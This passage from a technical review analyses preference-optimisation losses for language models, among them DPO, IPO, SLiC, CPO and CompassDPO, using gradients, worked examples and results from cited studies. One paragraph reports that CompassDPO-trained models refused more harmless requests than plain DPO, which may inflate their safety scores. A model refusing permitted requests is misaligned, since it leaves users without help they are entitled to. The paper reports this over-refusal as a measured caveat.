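Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, tested this on summarising Reddit posts with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. They trained it with the logistic and the squared loss, each with and without the reference policy in the margin, and tried values of β from 0.1 to 1. The logistic loss did best at β = 0.1. β made little difference with the squared loss, for which they report results at β = 0.5. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the summaries with those of the starting model at regular intervals.

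Summary quality improved at a similar rate under both losses at first and peaked at about 2,000 steps. It then collapsed under the logistic loss but largely held under the squared loss. On the last batch, the average margin was about 73 for the logistic loss and between 4.7 and 4.9 for the squared loss. The squared loss's margin was still above 2, the target that β = 0.5 implies, and the main text does not explain why. The log-probabilities of both responses fell under both losses, but much more steeply under the logistic loss. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this fall caused the collapse in quality.

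Agarwal and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on the curvature of the loss. Where a loss curves strongly, a policy whose loss is near the minimum must also have margins near the best ones, but where it is almost flat, very different policies can have nearly the same loss. At β = 0.1, raising h from 50 to 60 lowers the DPO loss by only 0.004, although the ratio of the two responses' probabilities grows 22,000-fold. Under the squared loss, raising h from 10 to 20 increases the loss from 0 to 1. They prove a bound on the distance between the learned policy and the best policy the loss can define, and this bound weakens as curvature falls. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the curvature of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. The proof assumes that the model class contains that best policy and that the data cover the responses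 it would give. They concede that the squared loss implies a less realistic model of preferences than Bradley-Terry, since it makes the probability of a preference a linear function of the reward gap.

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for IPO. They trained four models of 2.8 to 8 billion parameters on about 27,000 pairs labelled for safety. GPT-4.1 mini judged how often a model's answer was safer than the dataset's chosen response.

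| Model | DPO win rate | IPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 44.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 74.0% |

Neither DPO nor IPO leads consistently. Liu and colleagues then swapped the labels on a random share of the training pairs for Pythia, which should favour IPO if its target protects against wrong labels. Swapping 30% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate to 41.8% and IPO's to 42.2%, a slightly larger drop for IPO.

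The two studies differ in task, model and judge, but the length of training probably explains much of the contrast. Liu and colleagues trained for one epoch at a low learning rate, and in the summarisation experiment the losses also performed alike until the logistic loss passed its peak. Tang and colleagues also found similar peak quality across losses in 2024. IPO's finite target seems to help mainly when training goes on too long, so a developer who stops DPO at the right moment may gain little from switching to IPO.

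### Whether DPO pushes the rejected response harder

Several papers claim that DPO acts more strongly on the rejected response than on the chosen one. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, derive this by differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities. Feng and colleagues took a similar view in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024). With π_w and π_l for the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, the derivatives are

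∂L/∂π_w = −βσ(−βh) / π_w and ∂L/∂π_l = βσ(−βh) / π_l.

The derivative for the rejected response is larger in magnitude than the one for the chosen response by a factor of π_w/π_l. If the chosen response has probability 0.1, the rejected one has probability 0.001, and the push is 0.05, the derivatives are −0.5 for the chosen response and 50 for the rejected one. When β is below one and π_l approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit while the one for the chosen response approaches zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually loses its ability to improve chosen responses and ends up only suppressing rejected ones. They observed the same growth of the derivative in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses.

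The calculation is correct, but the asymmetry comes from differentiating with respect to probability rather than log-probability. A change of 0.0001 is a tenth of the rejected response's probability but only a thousandth of the chosen one's. With respect to log-probabilities, the derivatives are −0.05 and 0.05. For any loss that depends only on the margin, these two derivatives stay equal and opposite throughout training.

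Training updates the network's parameters, and changes probabilities and log-probabilities only through them. The gradient of π_l with respect to the parameters equals π_l times the gradient of log π_l. This factor of π_l cancels the 1/π_l in the loss's derivative with respect to π_l, so the parameter update contains no exploding term. Under DPO, the update's terms for the preferred and dispreferred responses shrink together as h grows.

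The loss gives both gradient vectors the same weight, but the two log-probabilities don't necessarily change by equal amounts. The vectors can differ in length and can overlap. The rejected response's log-probability often falls faster, and an explanation for that has to come from the vectors.

### Pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly

Training can widen the margin without making the chosen response more probable than the rejected one. If the reference policy gives the rejected response the higher probability, m starts below zero, and the order reverses only when h exceeds that initial deficit. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability. Training logs more often show reward accuracy, the share of pairs with h above zero, which can be high while ranking accuracy is low.

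In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of four open models of about 7 billion parameters trained with DPO or RLHF. On one dataset with four human raters per pair, the models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by total log-probability and 53% to 54% by average log-probability per token. The two measures differ because of response length. A model that optimised the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly would reach 93% to 99% by total log-probability, taking the median over several values of β. This ideal is probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote among only four raters as roughly 99.9% agreement.

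Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's public set of helpfulness comparisons and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they show in detail, the loss fell steadily, but by the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that were wrong at the start. Most of the improvement in the loss came from pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

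Reversals are rare because DPO's push on a pair weakens as h grows. If the reference policy's margin is −c, the order reverses when h reaches c, where the DPO loss is −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693 and the push at 0.05. By the time the order reverses, they have fallen to 0.313 and 0.027 for a deficit of 10, to 0.127 and 0.012 for a deficit of 20, and to 0.007 and 0.0007 for a deficit of 50. DPO can reverse any ranking in principle, but closing the last part of a large deficit takes a very long time. The hard pairs in these experiments were also substantially longer than the easy ones, so some of the large deficits may reflect length more than poor judgement of quality.

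IPO pushes harder at first, but its target leaves any deficit larger than 1/(2τ) uncorrected. For a pair with a smaller deficit, Chen and colleagues derive how low the loss has to fall to guarantee the right order. With a target of 5 and a reference margin of −3, it has to fall from 25 to 4, at h = 3. SLiC's original hinge has no such limit because it uses the model's own margin, m. When its loss on a pair reaches zero, m is at least δ, so the ranking is correct.

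A model can rank more preference pairs correctly while its answers get worse. Chen and colleagues varied the weight of the reference policy's margin in the DPO loss from zero to twice its usual value, and measured the models' win rate against a baseline with GPT-4 as the judge. While a model was still close to the reference policy, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Further from it, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still going down. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and they suspect that optimising the margin too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. All their training runs used a single dataset, which limits how far the finding generalises.

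Work from 2026 has tried to direct the push to the pairs that need it. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2026) note that DPO's push depends on how far the model has moved from the reference policy, regardless of which response the model ranks higher. Take one pair with a reference margin of 20 and another with −20. Both get a push of 0.05 at the start and 0.027 once h is 10, even though the first pair started in the right order and the second still has a margin of −10. They call the push on the first pair overfitting and the weak signal on the second underfitting. Both terms describe how DPO distributes its gradients, and a strong push on an easy pair doesn't by itself show that the model will do worse on new data.

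Deng and colleagues start from SimPO and replace its fixed target with one for each pair. If a pair's margin is below the batch average, its target is the number of standard deviations it falls below the average, multiplied by the average. With an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a pair at 0.5 gets a target of 3, and a pair at 3 gets a target of zero. A further exponential scaling step strengthens the signal on difficult pairs. They report higher ranking accuracy and better results on instruction following and reasoning than earlier methods. The instruction-following and reasoning results matter more, given the 2024 findings on win rate.

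### The pairs that dominate a batch

As training proceeds, the logistic loss concentrates on fewer pairs. In a batch of ten pairs with gradient vectors of equal length, each pair initially contributes 10%, measured by the squared size of its contribution. If nine pairs later have h = 30 and one has h = −10, that one contributes 96%. The squared loss can be even more sensitive to such a pair, because its push keeps growing as h falls, while the logistic push never exceeds β. The hinge loss gives equal weight to all pairs below the threshold.

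Liu and colleagues measured this concentration while training Pythia-2.8B with DPO for three epochs on the safety data. They tracked the share of the squared gradient size in each batch that came from the 30% of pairs that contributed most. This share rose during training, while the margin and the accuracy on validation pairs levelled off or got worse. They call the effect gradient dominance. They measured it on only this model, and for longer than their main experiments, which lasted one epoch.

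A pair that still has a high loss late in training may have a wrong label, or it may simply be hard. CompassDPO, their proposed method, treats these possibilities differently. For a few pairs that the model strongly ranks against the label, it mixes the normal loss with the loss for swapped labels. If the swapped loss has weight w, the push becomes

β( σ(−βh) − w ).

At h = −20 and β = 0.1, a weight of w = 0.3 lowers the push from 0.088 to 0.058. Mitchell's conservative DPO (2023) uses the same constant w for every pair, which also gives DPO a finite target. With w = 0.1, the push reaches zero at h = 22 and is negative above that.

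CompassDPO's second mechanism scales down the gradients of pairs in the top 30% of losses without removing them. With both mechanisms, Pythia's win rate rose from 44.2% to 59.9%, and with 30% of the labels swapped it rose from 41.8% to 55.1%. The second mechanism accounted for more of the gain than the first. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, Liu and colleagues removed the high-loss pairs from the batch. Some safety scores improved slightly, but the model did worse on tests of knowledge and conversation and refused more harmless requests. The model was evidently learning something useful from at least some of the removed pairs. CompassDPO itself also refused more harmless requests than plain DPO, so part of its higher safety score may come from greater caution.

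## What a target on the margin leaves undetermined

Even when training brings the margin of every pair exactly to its target, it fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses and leaves their actual values almost entirely open. How likely the chosen response becomes depends on other things, such as the data on other responses and the structure of the network.

### One equation for two probabilities

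Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1, which leaves 0.7 for all other responses. Let the target be h = ln 4, or about 1.39, which is IPO's target at τ = 0.36. The average DPO loss at β = 1 is also lowest at this margin if 80% of labellers prefer the chosen response, since the odds are then 4 to 1. The reference policy makes the chosen response twice as likely as the rejected one, so a model that meets the target makes it eight times as likely.

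The probabilities 0.8 and 0.1 have this ratio of 8 to 1, as do 0.4 and 0.05, and 0.0008 and 0.0001. With the first pair, the chosen response is four times as likely as before and the rejected one is unchanged. With the last, the chosen response is 250 times less likely than before and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely. In all three cases, the IPO loss is zero and the DPO loss on a pair labelled in favour of the chosen response is 0.223.

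The probabilities of the two responses cannot sum to more than one, so the chosen response's probability can rise to at most 8/9, an increase of 1.49 in log-probability. Its log-probability can, however, fall without limit.

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) also treats DPO and related methods as classifiers, and derives the whole set of solutions from this view. Training compares σ(βh), the predicted probability that the chosen response wins, with a label. A hard label is 1, and a soft label is 1 − ε, with ε between 0 and ½. DPO uses hard labels. In this description, IPO uses the soft label σ(½), about 62%, for every pair, with a squared loss on the log-odds.

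With a soft label, the loss on a pair is lowest when σ(βh) equals 1 − ε, which gives

π(y_w | x) = η · π(y_l | x), with η = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β) · π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x).

On a graph with the two probabilities as its axes, the solutions to this equation form a straight line from the origin to the point where the probabilities sum to one. Asadi and colleagues give an example with ε = 1/11, β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one, so η is 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy the equation, even though the rejected response has doubled in probability. Both probabilities can also shrink towards zero along the line. Every point on the line has the minimum cross-entropy loss, which is 0.305 here and not zero as the paper describes, because a soft label keeps the loss above zero. The paper proposes a further constraint that ties the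 two probabilities to their reference values.

Hard labels have no such line of exact solutions, since DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows. Asadi and colleagues briefly remark that the problem remains under-specified in this case, because developers stop training before the model fits the labels completely. Stopping at a particular loss on a pair fixes h, and each value of h has its own line. As h grows, the line turns towards the axis on which the rejected response has zero probability. In the limit, the rejected response only has to become negligible relative to the chosen one. The chosen response's probability may approach 1 or 0.3, or even zero if the rejected one's falls faster.

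SLiC's hinge loss sets a minimum for the margin instead of an exact value, so it is minimized by any pair of log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses that differs by at least that minimum. Only the supervised term in SLiC's objective can narrow this choice.

### Why DPO's derivation seems to give a unique answer

The KL-regularised objective has exactly one optimal policy, π*, but minimising the DPO loss does not necessarily lead to it. The loss comes from an equation that π* satisfies, and many other policies satisfy it too because it concerns only the difference between the rewards of two responses. The normalising sum Z(x), which depends on the reward of every possible response, cancels in that difference. This makes the loss computable, but it also removes the only term that links the pair to all other responses.

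The example shows how much depends on that term. The weight of a response is exp(r/β). With the rejected response's weight set to 1, the chosen response has a weight of 4. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by its weight, then rescales the results to sum to one. The table groups all other responses together and gives them a single weight.

| Weight of all else | Chosen | Rejected | All else |
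|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 (as good as the rejected response) | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.438 |
| 1.57 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 4 (as good as the chosen response) | 0.216 | 0.027 | 0.757 |
| 16 | 0.066 | 0.008 | 0.926 |
| 1,427 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.9991 |

Every line has h = ln 4 and is the correct optimum for some choice of rewards for the other responses. The lines include the three solutions from the start of the example.

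The chosen response becomes less likely whenever its weight is below Z(x), the average weight under the reference policy, which happens here when all else has a weight above 4.43. So the chosen response should lose probability if it is worse than what the model usually writes, even if it is better than the rejected one. Two poor answers, or two answers from a weaker model, can easily form such a pair, and RLHF would also make both less likely.

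The difference in quality need not be large, because developers usually set β well below 1. At β = 0.1, the last line of the table is optimal if labellers prefer the chosen response to the rejected one 53% of the time and prefer the other responses to the chosen one 64% of the time.

A fall in the preferred response's log-probability does not prove that training has gone wrong. But we cannot tell from the pair alone whether the fall is correct, because the loss is the same whether responses outside the pair are excellent or nonsense.

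### Comparisons that fix the whole policy

More comparisons can supply the missing information. Suppose labellers also compare the chosen response with all else, again treated as one response, and β is 1. If 20% of them prefer all else, its weight is 1 and the chosen response ends with probability 0.5. If 50% do, that probability is 0.216, and if 80% do, it is 0.066. The two preference rates fix two ratios, which determine all three probabilities because they sum to one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing the rejected response with all else would add nothing, because the odds for that comparison follow from the other two.

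K possible responses have K unknown probabilities. These must sum to 1, which gives one equation, and K − 1 comparisons give the rest if they link all the responses, directly or through other responses. If the comparisons leave the responses in separate groups, they determine the ratios of probabilities within each group but not each group's total probability. DPO also needs preference rates strictly between 0 and 100%, because no finite margin minimises its loss when the labels are unanimous.

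IPO's single minimum, which likewise requires pairs that can include every response, does not depend on Bradley-Terry and exists even for cyclical preferences.

A unique optimum can still be undesirable. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. A beats both alternatives, but if pairs are drawn uniformly from the three responses, B's average win rate is 66% and A's is 50.7%, counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie. With a uniform reference policy, IPO therefore makes B the most likely response. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that no fixed sampling distribution avoids such reversals for all preferences, although when one response beats every other, a distribution chosen for those particular preferences can always rank it first.

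Real datasets fall far short of these conditions. Many contain only one labeled pair per prompt, though the number of possible responses is enormous. IPO's guarantee concerns the expected loss over all pairs that could occur, but a single sampled pair links only two responses. Anything else the model learns about the prompt has to come from pairs for other prompts, through shared parameters.

### Responses that the data do not cover

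*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample based on this missing information, with three possible responses. The reference policy, which also generates the pairs, gives the third response zero probability, so no comparison includes it. RLHF's optimum also gives it zero probability, because any other value would make the KL divergence infinite. Lowering the probabilities of the first two responses by the same factor and giving the remainder to the third leaves the margin between the first two and the DPO loss unchanged, but the KL-regularised objective drops to minus infinity.

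Song and colleagues give DPO an advantage by assuming that it recovers the absolute reward of each covered response, not just the difference, up to a small error. Even then, at β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in both rewards lowers both probabilities by about 9.5% and moves that share of the total to the third response. With IPO, any amount of probability can move to the third response without any such error, because the exact minimum fixes only the ratio between the two covered responses. This does not contradict IPO's uniqueness result, which requires the sampling distribution to include every response.

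A language model's softmax never gives a response exactly zero probability, so its KL divergence from the reference policy stays finite. DPO's guarantee then depends on how well the reference policy covers the possible responses. Song and colleagues define global coverage by a number C, such that no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. They prove that DPO falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to C times the square root of the average squared reward error. But a policy can put all its probability on one response, so C is at least one divided by the smallest reference probability. If some response has a reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, C is at least 10⁶⁰, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

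The corresponding theorem for RLHF requires a weaker coverage assumption. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference policy, so coverage matters only for policies within that distance. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail on the same counterexample if the reward model could give the third response an infinite reward. Developers often clip or normalise rewards, so assuming bounded rewards is reasonable.

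The bound is loose, however. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 20, while moving 9.5% of the probability to a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ contributes only about 13. The two methods therefore differ less in a real model than in the counterexample. RLHF's practical advantage is that its objective penalizes such a move, while the DPO loss does not change.

### The constant that a reward model can ignore

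A separate reward model also learns only from differences in reward. But adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies each response's weight and the normalizer Z(x) by the same factor.

DPO's implicit reward cannot rise or fall for all responses at once, because the probabilities must sum to one. In the first example, halving the two probabilities from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.05 lowers both implicit rewards by 0.69 at β = 1. This leaves the loss unchanged, since it depends only on the difference between the two rewards, but the total probability of all other responses rises from 0.1 to 0.55.

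Using a reward model only partly solves this problem. Its training pairs also don't show how the two responses compare with all the others, and adding a constant to those two rewards alone would change RLHF's optimum. The reward model has to generalise to unlabelled text, and it may do so badly. But RLHF then applies the reward model's scores and the KL penalty to text that the policy has just written, whereas DPO training never uses such text.

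Song and colleagues tested whether it helps to add a KL penalty, computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the model, to the DPO loss on the dataset. Their method is called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). They trained Pythia models on summaries of Reddit posts and used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
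| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The sampling increased training time from 1–2 hours to 4–5. The results fit the theory, but the penalty favours solutions close to the reference policy and doesn't measure how good the other responses are. In the first example, the policy with the lowest KL divergence among all those with h = ln 4 gives the chosen response a probability of 0.24 and the rejected one 0.03, whatever the quality of the rest.

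When responses share features, preferences between some of them can provide information about the others. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 features, with rewards that were a linear function of those features. They drew 10,000 pairs from only 50 of the responses, which excluded the best one but were varied enough to determine all 16 coefficients. Both DPO and reinforcement learning correctly made the preferred responses in the data less likely on average and the unseen best response more likely.

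A repeat of the DPO experiment used 500 responses with no features in common and drew pairs from only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although their rewards were random. A language model does share features between responses, but nothing guarantees that those features extend people's preferences correctly to text outside the dataset.

### The same target for good and bad starting points

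Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, object to the target itself. They analyse losses that compare the two responses' probabilities relative to the reference policy and have a single minimum. These include DPO, IPO and the reference-adjusted version of SLiC. They assume that the reference policy already matches human preferences on some prompts and is poor on others. They prove that, under mild conditions on the data, if minimising such a loss improves the policy where it was poor, it also moves the policy away from human preferences where it had matched them.

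A small case illustrates the theorem. Take two prompts, A and B, with two possible responses each, where 80% of people prefer the first response. Hu and colleagues' ideal policy reflects these rates, so it gives the first response a probability of 0.8 on both prompts. Suppose the reference policy also gives it 0.8 on prompt A, but only 0.2 on prompt B. At β = 1, DPO's optimum has h = ln 4 for both prompts, which raises the first response's probability from 0.8 to 0.94 on A and from 0.2 to 0.5 on B. Lowering β to 0.5 brings B to the ideal 0.8, but A is then at 0.985.

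If the developer wants the model to give the better answer as often as possible, 0.985 is an improvement on 0.8. It is worse only if the model's probabilities should match the preference rates. RLHF's optimum also multiplies the reference probabilities by the same factor on both prompts, so the objection applies to the KL-regularised objective as much as to DPO.

Hu and colleagues also show that as β approaches zero, DPO's optimum concentrates all its probability on the single best response and does not approach their ideal policy. The proof assumes that preference rates are strictly between 0 and 1. They note that this may not hold for a dataset with only one labelled pair per prompt, as in some public datasets.

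They also prove that constraints on learning, such as early stopping and weight decay, invalidate the step in DPO's derivation that replaces the reward with the policy. This is a particular problem with hard labels, where the loss has no finite optimum without early stopping, but stopping early means the derivation no longer determines which policy training should produce.

### Does DPO need a reference policy that ranks pairs correctly?

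Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, attribute DPO's failures to a hidden assumption. RLHF's optimal policy has the margin

m* = m_ref + ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β,

where m_ref is the reference policy's margin. If the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, m* is negative, and RLHF's own optimum ranks the pair wrongly. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if m* is positive for every pair.

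A case with two responses contradicts the "only if". Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, β = 1, and 80% of labellers prefer the first response. RLHF's optimum gives the two responses probabilities of 0.31 and 0.69, so m* is −0.81 and the assumption fails. If the labels match the 80% preference, the DPO loss has its minimum at h = ln 4, which gives the same policy. Yang and colleagues themselves concede in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of m*.

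DPO and RLHF differ if all the labels favour the first response, because DPO then pushes h towards infinity. They differ even when the reference probabilities are both 0.5, where the assumption holds. In that case, RLHF's optimal probability for the first response is 0.8, while DPO's approaches 1.

The paper's proof has the same weakness. To show that the methods differ when the assumption fails, it starts from RLHF's optimum, raises one pair's margin slightly and finds that the DPO loss falls. With hard labels, this step works for any pair and doesn't depend on the assumption failing. The proof of the other direction uses the true preference rates instead. So the difference the paper identifies is between hard labels and known preference rates, a difference Azar and colleagues had already discussed in 2023.

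Wrongly ranked pairs are nevertheless common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset violated the assumption. The reward term in m* averaged only 0.20, while the reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.7. The 45.5% figure therefore mostly reflects how often the reference policy gives the rejected response a higher total log-probability, which can happen just because the chosen response is longer. An average of 0.20 at β = 0.1 also corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, this would mean that labellers prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time, so the rewards may not be on the scale the theory requires.

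The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a term from βh:

L_CPO = −log σ( βh − γ · [ 1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x) ] ).

The term depends only on the reference policy, so it stays constant during training. It raises the target margin and can correct a wrong ranking, but the loss still depends on the policy only through h. In the first example with γ = 0.05, the term is 0.75, and with 80% agreement at β = 1 the target for h rises from 1.39 to 2.14. The chosen response then has to be 16.9 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.047 satisfy this, as do 0.0008 and 0.000047. CPO changes the required ratio between the two probabilities but doesn't determine either one. The paper's guarantee that the chosen response outranks the rejected one still allows both to be extremely unlikely.

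CPO's derivation is also unsound. It adds γ times the average margin to RLHF's objective. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, this margin grows without limit while the KL divergence stays finite, so the new objective has no maximum. In the first example, moving the rejected response's entire probability of 0.1 to responses outside the pair produces a KL divergence of only 0.107.

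The size of the subtracted term is another problem. If a 200-token response has a reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, the term is at least γ · 10⁶⁰, which would keep the push at its maximum for any realistic margin. The derivation also replaces the optimal policy's unknown probabilities with the reference policy's. At β = 0.1, the paper's error bound for this substitution would require γ below about 10⁻⁶² for such a response, but the main experiments use γ = 0.25. The formula would need some rescaling, such as an average over tokens, to behave as the theory describes.

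The E-CPOC variant starts from a sounder objective, which sets an explicit minimum for each pair's margin. Its loss still subtracts a constant from βh, so it leaves the same freedom. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested it in experiments. To extend their results from single margins to the whole policy, they require the comparisons for each prompt to form a connected graph. A single pair meets this condition but fixes only one ratio. To determine the whole policy, the graph would have to include every response the model could give.

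CPO did better than DPO in the experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6% against DPO's 25.1%, and on Arena-Hard it was 32.6% against 28.9%. The gap was much larger after Yang and colleagues deliberately degraded the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the dataset. CPO then scored between 24.3% and 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO between 15.5% and 17.2%.

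Correcting negative reference margins does not seem to explain the whole benefit. With the same newer judge, a simpler version of DPO that replaces these margins with zero scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, while CPO scored 34.0%. AlpacaEval 2 measures the quality of the model's answers, so a higher score is not evidence that the chosen responses kept their probability.

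## Why the two log-probabilities rise and fall together

Every training step changes the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues analyzed a single step of gradient descent and found that the size and direction of each change depend on the gradients of both responses. They named this dependence gradient entanglement.

### A single DPO step

Let a and b be the gradients of log π(y_w | x) and log π(y_l | x) with respect to the model's parameters. A step of gradient descent on one pair changes the parameters by C(a − b), where C is positive and equals the learning rate times the push.

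If the step is small, any quantity changes by approximately the inner product of its own gradient with the step. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which ignores curvature. The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Applied to the two log-probabilities, the expansion gives

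change in log π(y_w | x) ≈ C ( ‖a‖² − ⟨a, b⟩ )

change in log π(y_l | x) ≈ C ( ⟨a, b⟩ − ‖b‖² ).

In the first line, ‖a‖² is the increase in the chosen response's log-probability from pushing that response up, and ⟨a, b⟩ is the decrease from pushing the rejected response down in the same step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, lowering the rejected response's log-probability also lowers the chosen one's. Likewise, in the second line, raising the chosen response's log-probability also raises the rejected one's.

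Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, C‖a − b‖². This is positive unless a = b, so to first order the step widens the margin. The chosen response becomes more likely only if ⟨a, b⟩ is below ‖a‖², and the rejected one becomes less likely only if ⟨a, b⟩ is below ‖b‖². Yuan and colleagues call this pair of inequalities the gradient condition. The table gives three examples with C = 1.

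| ‖a‖² | ‖b‖² | ⟨a, b⟩ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

With an inner product of 3, the chosen response's log-probability rises and the rejected one's falls, as a developer would want. With an inner product of 5, both fall, and the margin grows only because the rejected one falls further. In the last line, the chosen response has the longer gradient, and both log-probabilities rise. The chosen one cannot fall while the rejected one rises, because the inner product would have to exceed both squared lengths, and it never exceeds the product of the two lengths.

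Gradients that point in similar directions therefore move the two log-probabilities the same way only if their lengths differ enough. Dividing the first inequality by both lengths shows that the chosen log-probability rises when the cosine is below ‖a‖/‖b‖. If the gradients have equal length, this ratio is 1 and the log-probabilities always move in opposite directions, however similar the gradients are. With ‖a‖ = 2 and ‖b‖ = 3, as in the first two lines, the chosen log-probability falls once the cosine exceeds 0.67.

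*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives two guarantees from this that hold whatever the inner product is. The chosen response becomes more likely if its gradient is the longer of the two, and the rejected response becomes less likely if its gradient is longer. For example, if the chosen response's gradient has length 2 and the rejected response's has length 3, the chosen response can lose at most 2 and the rejected one must lose at least 3.

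They also claim that the chosen response's probability always gains on the rejected one's. This is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001. Multiplying the log-probability changes in the second line of the table by these probabilities gives probability changes of −0.1C and −0.004C, so the chosen response loses far more probability even though the margin grows.

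### Losses that weight the two responses differently

For a general loss L, let d_w be the rate at which the loss falls as the chosen log-probability rises, and d_l the rate at which it rises with the rejected log-probability:

d_w = −∂L/∂ log π(y_w | x) and d_l = ∂L/∂ log π(y_l | x).

The step is then η(d_w a − d_l b), where η is the learning rate, and the two changes become

change in log π(y_w | x) ≈ η ( d_w ‖a‖² − d_l ⟨a, b⟩ )

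change in log π(y_l | x) ≈ η ( d_w ⟨a, b⟩ − d_l ‖b‖² ).

When both weights are positive, the chosen response's log-probability rises if ⟨a, b⟩ is below (d_w/d_l)‖a‖², and the rejected response's falls if ⟨a, b⟩ is below (d_l/d_w)‖b‖². Raising d_w/d_l makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, a ratio d_w/d_l of 1 lowers both log-probabilities. With d_w = 1.5 and d_l = 1, the chosen log-probability changes by +1 and the rejected one by −1.5. Raising d_w to 2 makes these changes +3 and +1, so both rise. The chosen log-probability rises while the rejected one falls only when the ratio is between 1.25 and 1.8.

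Yuan and colleagues put about ten losses into a common template, but the signs they give for IPO and SPPO do not fit it. The weights below come from differentiating the losses directly.

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the margin h. Both weights are βσ(−βh) for DPO and 2(1/(2τ) − h) for IPO on whole-response log-probabilities. The ratio of the weights is 1 in each case, so the choice between the two losses affects only the size of the step, unless h is above IPO's target. Both IPO weights are then negative, which reverses the sign of every change. If a pair's two log-probabilities both fell as h rose to the target, both will rise when h is above it.

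If SLiC's extra supervised term acts on the chosen response, then d_w = 1 + λ and d_l = 1 while the margin is below δ. With λ = 1, the chosen log-probability in the example changes by +3 and the rejected one by +1. Once the margin reaches δ, the hinge switches off, so d_w = λ and d_l = 0. The chosen log-probability then changes by +4 and the rejected one by +5, because the rejected response has the longer gradient and points in nearly the same direction. This shrinks the margin by 1, and if the margin drops below δ, the hinge switches on again. For such a pair, SLiC would hold the margin near δ while both responses become more likely.

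This calculation assumes that the supervised target is the chosen response, as it is in Yuan and colleagues' version of the loss and in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024). In the original loss of Zhao and colleagues, the target y_ref may be a different text. If r is the gradient of y_ref's log-probability, the supervised term adds λ⟨a, r⟩ to the change in the chosen response's log-probability and λ⟨b, r⟩ to the change in the rejected one's. The term then protects the chosen response only to the extent that the gradient of that response's log-probability is similar to r.

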